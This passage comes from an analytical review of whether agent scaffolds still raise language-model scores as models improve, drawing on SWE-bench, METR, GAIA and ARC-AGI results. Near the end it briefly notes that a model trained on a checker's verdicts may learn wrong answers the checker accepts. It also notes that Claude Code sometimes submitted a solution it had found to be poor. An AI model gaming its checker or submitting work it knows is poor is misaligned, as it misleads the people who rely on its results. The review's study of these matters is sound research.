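The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In two cases, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where a team should help according to the rule. With a team, GPT-5-nano fell from 32.7% to 19.3% on the telecoms tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 34.0% to 12.0%. With no cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many output tokens.

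Many conversations ended because the team ran out of tokens. Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3% of the telecoms tasks alone and 10.7% as a team, which ran out of tokens in 68% of the conversations. Splitting the work also didn't measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, although that was one of the main reasons for having a separate planner and policy adviser.

However, this team had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator didn't have the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered operations that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Giving the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix.

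The results are strong evidence against this particular team and weaker evidence against teams of agents in customer service generally. They varied too much between models and companies to show whether a team's benefit falls as the single agent improves. In the one tied case, changing just the model that played the customer produced a ten-point gain for the team.

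## Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Earlier sections described two systems that soon lost much of their advantage: o3 did without o1-ioi's hand-built selection procedure, and o1-preview beat Medprompt with a plain prompt. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and the several researchers who have compared scaffolds across a range of models report conflicting results.

Some of the conflict comes from measuring gains in percentage points. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a scaffold's gain in points has to shrink once the model succeeds at nearly every task alone. Suppose a scaffold always doubles the odds of success. It would raise a model from 20% to 33%, from 50% to 67%, from 80% to 89%, or from 95% to 97%. The gain grows from 13 points to 17 and then falls to 9 and 2, even though the odds double each time. A smaller gain in points is therefore better evidence that a scaffold helps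 less if the scaffold also multiplies the odds by a smaller factor.

### The narrowing gap on SWE-bench

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, to compare the strongest model of each period in a minimal ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the better scaffold increased the average success rate by almost 40%. It had begun to narrow by the latest tests, which included models released up to October 2025.

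The UK AI Security Institute doesn't conclude that scaffolds are becoming less useful. The benchmark may be saturated, and developers may not have had time yet to build good scaffolds for the latest models. Historically, the newest model in a minimal loop performed worse than the previous generation's best agent.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified in which different scaffolds used the same model. The table shows how much higher three larger scaffolds scored than mini-SWE-agent, the small agent with only a command shell. Mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64.9% with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. The last two columns give the gains as odds.

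| Scaffold | Gain with 3.7 Sonnet | Gain with 4 Sonnet | Odds with 3.7 Sonnet | Odds with 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | +9.6 points | +4.1 points | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| OpenHands | +13.6 points | +5.5 points | × 1.8 | × 1.3 |
| An entry listed as "Tools" | +10.4 points | +7.5 points | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |

The gains shrank on both scales, so the limit of 100% doesn't fully explain why they shrank. But the practical limit may be about 84%, because OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the tasks. If no system solved any of the flawed tasks, "Tools" multiplied the odds of solving a sound task by 1.8 with both models. Even then, SWE-agent and OpenHands helped the newer model less.

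The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar narrowing over a longer period. The best and worst scaffolds were 16 points apart with GPT-4o, 20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only about 4 with "Claude Opus 4/4.5". But the last figure combines two models. The survey lists mini-SWE-agent at 76.8%, presumably with Opus 4.5, since Hu and colleagues list it at 67.6% with Opus 4. With Opus 4 alone, "Tools" beat mini-SWE-agent by 5.6 points.

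Scores on this benchmark still vary widely between scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. This is compatible with the Institute's curves, which compare the best scaffold with a simple one. A range from best to worst also includes scaffolds that do worse than the simple one, and developers can still build those around a better model.

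Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a coding product with many more components. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with the strongest, a drop that could be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest and helped those in the middle more. With the strongest DeepSeek model, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent nearly tied, at 34.3% and 33.7%. Saturation can't explain the near tie, since both systems failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

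### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. At each step, Triframe gets a strategy from an adviser, has several copies of the model propose actions, and carries out the action that other copies rate highest.

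Critics suspected that these scaffolds made models look weaker than they were, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding products. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, using Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. It recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

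A shortage of computation probably wasn't the reason, because the time horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million. The products were at a disadvantage because their developers had designed them for a person who checks in on the work. Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. Claude Code sometimes completed its plan before noticing that the solution was poor, then submitted it anyway.

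This is good evidence that the extra features of two commercial products added little on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence that gains shrink as models improve. METR hadn't found major improvements when it tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 or later with Opus 4, so there was no large early gain that could have shrunk. All four scaffolds also gave the model tools and a loop, so the test doesn't measure what those basic components contribute.

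### Teams of agents

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested whether multi-agent systems keep their advantage with a better model. They took the published results for three systems using ChatGPT and repeated the tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Test and multi-agent system | ChatGPT, one agent | ChatGPT, team | Gemini, one agent | Gemini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
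| HumanEval (programming), MetaGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| MBPP (programming), self-collaboration | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics), debate | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The teams gained between 8 and 21 points with ChatGPT, but at most 3 with Gemini. The gains shrank not only because Gemini had less room to improve, since the teams multiplied ChatGPT's odds of success by 1.7 to 3.5 and Gemini's by only 1.1 to 1.5. However, the ChatGPT results came from the people who designed the systems and could tune them for that model. Gao and colleagues then used the same systems with Gemini, a model from another company. A team designed for Gemini might have gained more.

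Another part of the study doesn't show the same decline. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, both the single agent and the team solved more questions, but the number that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved stayed about the same. The team's net advantage is the difference between those two numbers, so it can't have changed much either.

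Teams also kept their lead on AIME, a contest that was the hardest mathematics test in the study. But there a team used 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens as a single agent. A vote among many single-agent answers might have gained as much with the same number of tokens.

### Harder tasks

Hu and colleagues found a different pattern on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to recreate a whole program by studying how the original behaves. OpenCode was no better than mini-SWE-agent for the weaker models, and only the newest models consistently gained from it. On the full set of 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 with OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.5. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode added only 2.7 and 0.6 points for the same two models. On GitTaskBench, a set of varied tasks that use existing code, OpenCode also did better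 only once models were good enough.

One explanation for both patterns is that a scaffold helps most when a task is moderately hard for the model. A model that is too weak for the task can't use the extra tools well, and one that can already do the task easily doesn't need them. As models improve, they pass through that middle range on one benchmark after another. Researchers who follow a single benchmark may therefore see the gain shrink, while those who start with harder tasks see it grow.

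Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Tools for reading and editing files raised the ProgramBench score by 4.6 points with Qwen and 3.5 with DeepSeek. Subagents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 5.9 and 4.5 points. General-purpose subagents lowered the scores. Compressing the agent's history also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the agent lost requirements it needed later.

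All the components together added 7.4 points with Qwen and 6.2 with DeepSeek. They increased input tokens by only 16% and 7%, and output tokens by 38% and 13%, so the gain probably didn't come mainly from more computation. But both models ran with their thinking modes off. A model that can reason at length before acting might have planned its own exploration and gained less from the components.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, compared two agents on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small visual games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. One was a general agent that could write any program, and the other had a scaffold designed for these games. The scaffold organised the work but supplied no extra rules or solutions. The tests used newer models with their reasoning on, and the specialised agent still did better, even with GPT-5.6-sol.

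Part of the specialised agent's advantage came from how it handled restarts. The general agent already had an instruction about when to restart a game, but the model evidently didn't follow it reliably. When Rodionov told the model not to restart games and had a script do so after each loss, the general agent recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap. However, the experiment didn't match the amount of computation the agents used, and an earlier study by Rodionov had found that a better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice between specialised scaffolds.

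### The GAIA experiment

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most direct test of whether scaffolds make less difference to stronger models. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, publishing its predictions before collecting the data. One prediction was that scaffolds would make less difference to stronger models.

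Starace ran five models in three scaffolds. The first was a standard ReAct loop. The second had a planner, an actor that carried out the plan, and a rater that could send the work back. The third wrote one plan and then executed it. Each combination had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The table shows Level 2 accuracy, excluding runs that ended because of a particular software fault.

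| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points. On the easier questions, the gaps shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. A regression on all the results confirmed that the effect of a scaffold depended on the model, but it did not show that stronger models were less sensitive, so Starace rejected the prediction.

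However, the scaffolds had different tools. The ReAct agent operated a web browser page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor instead. Opus's 28-point gain may have come from better organisation, better tools, or both.

Comparing only the two scaffolds with identical tools gives a very different result. On Level 2, their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. The gap was smaller for stronger Claude models, as Starace had predicted. Gemini is an exception, with a statistically significant gap of 11 points, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Two scaffolds are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison removes most of the evidence that the strongest Claude model was the most sensitive to how its work was organised.

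The software fault also makes the size of the gap uncertain. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 didn't finish, all with Claude models. Most failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read, mainly in the two scaffolds with the search tool. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers cuts the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14, which may understate it. Leaving them out may overstate the gap, because the fault occurred after the software had removed old material from an agent's history and so may have affected long runs on hard questions more often.

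Starace had also planned to let the models reason before answering, but turned reasoning off for all of them to control costs. A separate planner may help much less when the model can plan in its own reasoning, so the study doesn't show how sensitive these models are to scaffolds when they are run with reasoning on, as they normally are.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. On Level 2, the ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt. The agents with a planner, actor and rater averaged about 9 calls and 3,100 tokens, and still did better than the ReAct agents with every model.

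### How much do scaffolds explain?

Another way to judge the importance of scaffolds is to collect many results and calculate how much of the variation comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Two such calculations gave nearly opposite answers.

One study used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project to test agents under common conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The project records the cost and result of each run. For most benchmarks, it used a scaffold that earlier researchers had built for that kind of task. On three of them, it also used a generalist scaffold, with the same tools and prompts for each benchmark.

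The specialised scaffolds were more accurate than the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the best scaffold depended on the model. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another.

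Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version of this data, with 18 models, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They converted each success rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that a gain near 100% counted for more. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price explained about 52% of the variation in log-odds. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the generalist at about a hundredth of the price.

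The other calculation comes from IBM's Exgentic study, by Bandel and colleagues. The blog post *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026) reports that the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variation in Exgentic's results and the scaffold only 0.6%. Rodionov also describes models as mattering more overall, but adds that the scaffold still made a difference for individual models.

The results disagree at least partly because the studies tested different kinds of scaffold. Exgentic tested five general agents, including Claude Code and two versions of ReAct, on six benchmarks without adapting them to each task. All five could do roughly the same things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one generalist, and such comparisons had already shown large differences on the leaderboard. They note that a specialised scaffold may also fit its benchmark too closely to work as well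 elsewhere.

Controlling for price could matter as much. Suppose one model scores 40% at $1 per task and another scores 60% at $10. In a plain comparison, the choice of model explains the whole difference, but in a regression that includes price, the higher price can explain most of it. A scaffold that gets the same score with a tenth of the tokens would look unimportant in the plain comparison and very important in the regression. Neither the blog post nor Rodionov mentions a price adjustment in Exgentic, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains.

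Scaffolds with similar accuracy can differ greatly in cost. In a smaller experiment, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 command-shell tasks. For a given model, the success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

Averaging across models can also hide the effect of scaffolds. If one model scores 60% in scaffold A and 40% in scaffold B, and another model scores the reverse, both scaffolds average 50%. The choice of scaffold then appears not to matter, although each model scores 20 points higher in the right one. This may be why Exgentic found such a small share for scaffolds overall even though they mattered for individual models.

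### Measuring a trend

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose running every model in every scaffold and dividing the variation in scores into three parts:

total variance = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction

The first two parts come from the averages for each model and each scaffold. The interaction is the remainder, which arises when a scaffold suits some models better than others, as in the example with A and B.

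Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds often matter more than the choice between leading models on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold, while moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code added 9.5 points to its score. But leading models are similar almost by definition. Adding a model from two years earlier would increase the variance between models without changing what any scaffold does. The share of variance due to scaffolds depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers include, so it can't show a trend on its own.

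A trend study would instead ask whether the gain from a scaffold changes with the ability of the model. Let A be a model's ability, measured on separate tasks, and let S be 1 with the scaffold and 0 with a minimal agent. A simple version of the regression is:

log-odds of success = a + bA + sS + gAS

The scaffold's gain in log-odds is s + gA. If g is negative, the gain shrinks as models improve. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that g may be negative on easy tasks and positive on hard ones, so the study would need to estimate g separately at several levels of difficulty.

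No existing study has everything needed to test whether the gains shrink as models improve. The test would need several generations of models from at least two companies, all with the same tools and with reasoning on. The minimal agent should have as large a budget as the elaborate one, including for repeated attempts. Each model should also run in both the original scaffold and a version that developers have had a fixed amount of time to adapt to that model. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell an outdated scaffold from one that a better model no longer needs.

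The study would also have to be large. Measuring a change in the gain requires four success rates, for the older and newer models, each with and without the scaffold. If all four are near 50% and each comes from n independent tasks, the standard error of the change is about 1/√n, or 11 points with GAIA's 86 harder questions and 6 points with 300 tasks. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 1,600 tasks per rate. Using the same tasks for all four rates would reduce the error, so fewer would be needed.

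A study of six models in four scaffolds on 1,600 tasks would need 38,400 runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on its 21,730 runs, so at the same average price the study would cost roughly $70,000. Tasks hard enough to challenge the newest models would probably cost far more per run. Even in 2025, Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that running it would cost $20,000.

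## Which gains move into the model?

Absorption happens when a newer model does on its own what used to require outside components. Developers can teach the model habits that a scaffold used to impose, or train it inside the scaffold it will later use. A company can also move the components onto its own servers and sell the result under one model's name, which can look the same to a customer.

### Learning to plan and check

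Many early scaffolds prompted a model to plan, criticise its draft and try again. Reinforcement learning can teach these habits if the training program can score final answers. The training makes reasoning that led to right answers more likely, so if rechecking a step tends to help, the model rechecks more often.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for right answers and for following a required format. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, its average score with a single answer rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking a majority vote over many answers raised the score to 86.7%, so sampling still added almost 16 points after the model had learned to check itself.

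Through reinforcement learning, o3 also learned to compare a fast program with a slow one, which replaced part of o1-ioi's hand-built procedure.

### Training inside the scaffold

A model can also learn to use a particular scaffold well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the scaffold the company uses for long tasks. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply or tool call, and the scaffold keeps that reasoning in the conversation. When the conversation gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI trains its models with this scaffold and also uses it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

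Outside developers can do the same with open models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs a Qwen model inside Codex. A recorder saves the exact tokens of each run and the probability the model gave each token. Frieder used such runs for further reinforcement learning. Because the model changes during training, the training program needs the saved probabilities to account for the difference between the version that produced a run and the version it is updating.

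In this kind of absorption, the model gets better at working with the scaffold, but the scaffold stays. It may even become harder to remove, because the model has learned to rely on it.

### Several parts under one name

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the product as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for more thought. OpenAI trained the router partly on cases where users had switched models themselves, and said it planned to merge these abilities into a single model later. Google's Deep Think mode likewise combines its parallel attempts into one reply under the Gemini name.

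The router and the parallel attempts are still there, but the user can't see them, change them or compare the product with and without them.

### Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, are a useful case because both compound systems and single models have led them. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten members of the public attempted each task, and every task in the final set was solved by at least two of them.

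The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, tests models on ARC-AGI-2 without a scaffold. The model receives the task and returns a grid. Under its testing policy, the foundation does not allow code execution or web search by default.

In late 2025, Poetiq built a refinement system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder, the system works in a loop, running code, checking the result, fixing errors and combining several independent runs. The example pairs serve as an imperfect verifier. A program that gets any of them wrong has the wrong rule, but one that gets them all right may still fail on the new grid.

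ARC Prize (2025) verified that the system raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Nobody published a score for Gemini alone with that budget, so some of the 23-point gain may have come from extra computation that a simple vote among Gemini's answers could also have used.

Later models passed Poetiq's score without it. The table combines the 2025 figures with those in ARC Prize's *Results*.

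| Date | Model or system | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's system | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

Poetiq's system led the best single model by 16 points, but single models overtook it within a few months. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 35 points ahead of it. A scaffold around GPT-6.2 Astra could add at most 4.2 points.

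Better reasoning probably explains much of this rise. ARC Prize describes a reasoning model's chain of thought as a kind of refinement loop, in which the model proposes a rule, finds that it doesn't fit and tries another. On one task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000.

Familiarity with the test probably helped too. Deep Think correctly named the colours that ARC tasks assign to the numbers 3 and 6, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material, but couldn't say how much this familiarity raised scores. The official tests add no loop around the model, but they can't show how many attempts a company's own servers make before replying.

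Elaborate systems still mattered where hardware was scarce. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the leading commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%. Frieder's system reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors. In that system, several agents wrote and tested programs separately, and a refiner then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The open models had also improved, so the 67-point rise can't be attributed to the systems alone.

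### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games whose rules and goals a player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with humans, so a model that solves a game by trying everything gets little credit.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found two causes in the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

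OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores from both kinds of setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference:

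- The **Standard harness** gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes, but it has to decide what to write in them.
- The **Provider Adapter harness** uses the memory features that the model's own company designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on games that aren't public. The costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest $100.

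| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning turned off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Extra computation can't explain the adapter's advantage, because the adapter cost less at every effort level and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both setups solved. Poetiq's gain, by contrast, came with a 38-fold increase in cost.

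Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% for Fable, presumably with an adapter, so whether Fable or GPT-6.2 Astra ranks higher seems to depend on the setup.

Each score depends on both the model and the software around it. OpenAI presented the 99.9% at GPT-6 Astra's launch as the model's own achievement, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credited the harness. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, doesn't run code and doesn't check answers. The model had to discover the rules itself, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But it did much worse without software that preserved its earlier reasoning.

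The gap probably has two causes, which these tests don't separate. Any player would do worse after losing its earlier plans, and a model trained with retained reasoning may be affected more because it has had less practice at writing everything important into its notes. Testing a model trained without retained reasoning in both setups would help show how much each cause matters.

More elaborate scaffolds have had mixed results on these games. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, self-reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. But in the first milestone round of the 2026 competition, one of the three leading entries did best with all its extra components turned off, according to ARC Prize. In Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, each agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and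 reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together rather than to any single one.

### What training can't supply

However capable a model is, it needs other parts of the system to supply new facts and enforce access rules. More frequent training would shorten the delay in learning new facts but not eliminate it. Training on private records would make access to them harder to control. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' files, one patient's questions might lead it to reveal another's diagnosis.

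Running code also gives a model information it may not be able to predict. A model can often work out what a short program will print, but the result may depend on the files on a particular computer, the version of a library or how long a network takes to respond. In one of ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs while it played. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. The model had learned to write its own tools in training, but it still needed results from the game to find out whether its predictions were right.

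Finally, a model can't provide a check that is independent of itself. Even a model that is good at finding its own errors can miss an error when it writes an answer and miss it again when it checks. If a checker's verdicts are used as the training reward, the model may also learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. A developer who wants independent evidence therefore needs a test that wasn't used in training, or a proof checker like those used in mathematics.

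Training does affect how well a model uses these outside sources. A better model may search at better times, request more relevant files and interpret failed tests more accurately.

### Tools and the token limit

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two arguments that a code interpreter lets a model solve more problems, even when the question contains all the necessary information.

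The first concerns outputs that a model has almost no chance of guessing. Suppose a problem requires the m-bit output of a function with no pattern to learn. A model without tools can only guess, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in a trillion at 40 bits. Further training on text alone wouldn't improve those odds. A model that can call the function just copies the result.

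The second argument concerns length. Suppose a method takes N steps, each step takes c tokens to write out, and the model has a limit of B tokens. The model can carry out the method in text only if:

cN ≤ B

With an interpreter, it writes a program of k tokens and reads back a result of r tokens, so it needs only:

k + r ≤ B

A loop that runs ten million times takes no more tokens to write than one that runs ten times. At five tokens per step, a model with a limit of one million tokens could write out at most 200,000 steps. A simulation of ten million steps would take 50 million tokens to write out, but perhaps a few hundred as a program. For any fixed limit, a large enough problem of this kind will fit only if the model has a tool that runs code.

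The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The computer's work doesn't count towards the limit. If the limit covered time or money instead, a slow program could exceed it too.
- The program and its result are short. A program that printed every step would use up the tokens it was meant to save.
- The model can write a correct program. The proof shows that a solution fits within the limit, not that the model will find it.
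- Both models use the same method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to N takes N steps by brute force, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the answer at once. A model that finds such a shortcut doesn't need the program.

The limit also applies to one continuous piece of reasoning. The system that completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi avoided the limit by giving each step to new agents, along with a short description of the puzzle. Splitting the work can get around a token limit without a code interpreter, though at a much higher cost.

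Lin and Xu also trained models on competition mathematics with and without a Python interpreter. The model with the interpreter had higher coverage, including on problems that depended more on insight than on long calculations. This supports their claim for mathematics, where exact computation often helps. It is weaker evidence for tasks such as writing an essay, which may have no step that a program could usefully do.

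### The bitter lesson

People who expect scaffolds to disappear often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first but later held back progress, and simpler methods with more computation overtook those systems.

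Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on its early reasoning models, made a similar argument about scaffolds in a June 2025 interview on the *Latent Space* podcast. He said developers had built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did better when given the question directly, and the scaffolds sometimes made their results worse. Brown expected more capable models to replace today's scaffolds too, and he expected routers to become unnecessary once a company had a single unified model.

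The histories of Medprompt and o1-ioi fit this prediction. Routers have lasted longer. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router two months after the interview, although the company planned to remove the router.

Sutton names learning and search as two general methods that keep improving with more computation, and he doesn't predict that every component will disappear. A panel of five doctors with hand-written roles builds in human ideas about how to work, so his lesson probably applies to it. Sampling a thousand programs and testing each one is search, and his argument gives no reason to expect search to stop helping, though a company may move it onto its own servers.

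Engineers who expect compound systems to last are usually thinking of other components. The Berkeley post predicted that compound systems would stay ahead, partly because they can use current data, enforce access rules and control outputs. In 2025, ARC Prize expected general refinement loops to move "behind the API" of commercial models, and specialised knowledge and verifiers to stay with the developers who understood each task.

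These views conflict less than they appear to. Brown was mainly talking about components that made up for weak reasoning, and a model that reasoned perfectly would still need permission to open a confidential file. Someone could accept his forecast and still keep the permission system, the database and the tests.

Memory is moving only partly into the model. Models increasingly choose what to save and how to summarise it, as Astra did in its notes. The storage stays outside, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that its design can still greatly affect how well the strongest models perform. The system in the competition's best paper in 2026 kept a complete record of what a model had seen and done, and let the model search it with code. This approach needs both a capable model and a record that the model hasn't shortened or rewritten.

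Checking may split in the same way. Models are taking over routine review of their own drafts, while the final test stays outside the model wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Whether other components move into the model may depend on cost. A company won't spend millions of dollars training a skill into a model if twenty lines of code provide it reliably.

### Inspecting what remains

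When a gain moves into the model, it changes what people can inspect. On the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read the notes Astra kept, which were compressed but intelligible. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", was part of a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in a puzzle. With the adapter, Astra scored much higher, but ARC Prize couldn't read the reasoning that passed from one request to the next. ARC Prize could still publish every action in the games.

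Components outside the model leave a fuller record, but reading it is hard work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had human experts study more than 150 runs of multi-agent systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking. In one example, agents wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

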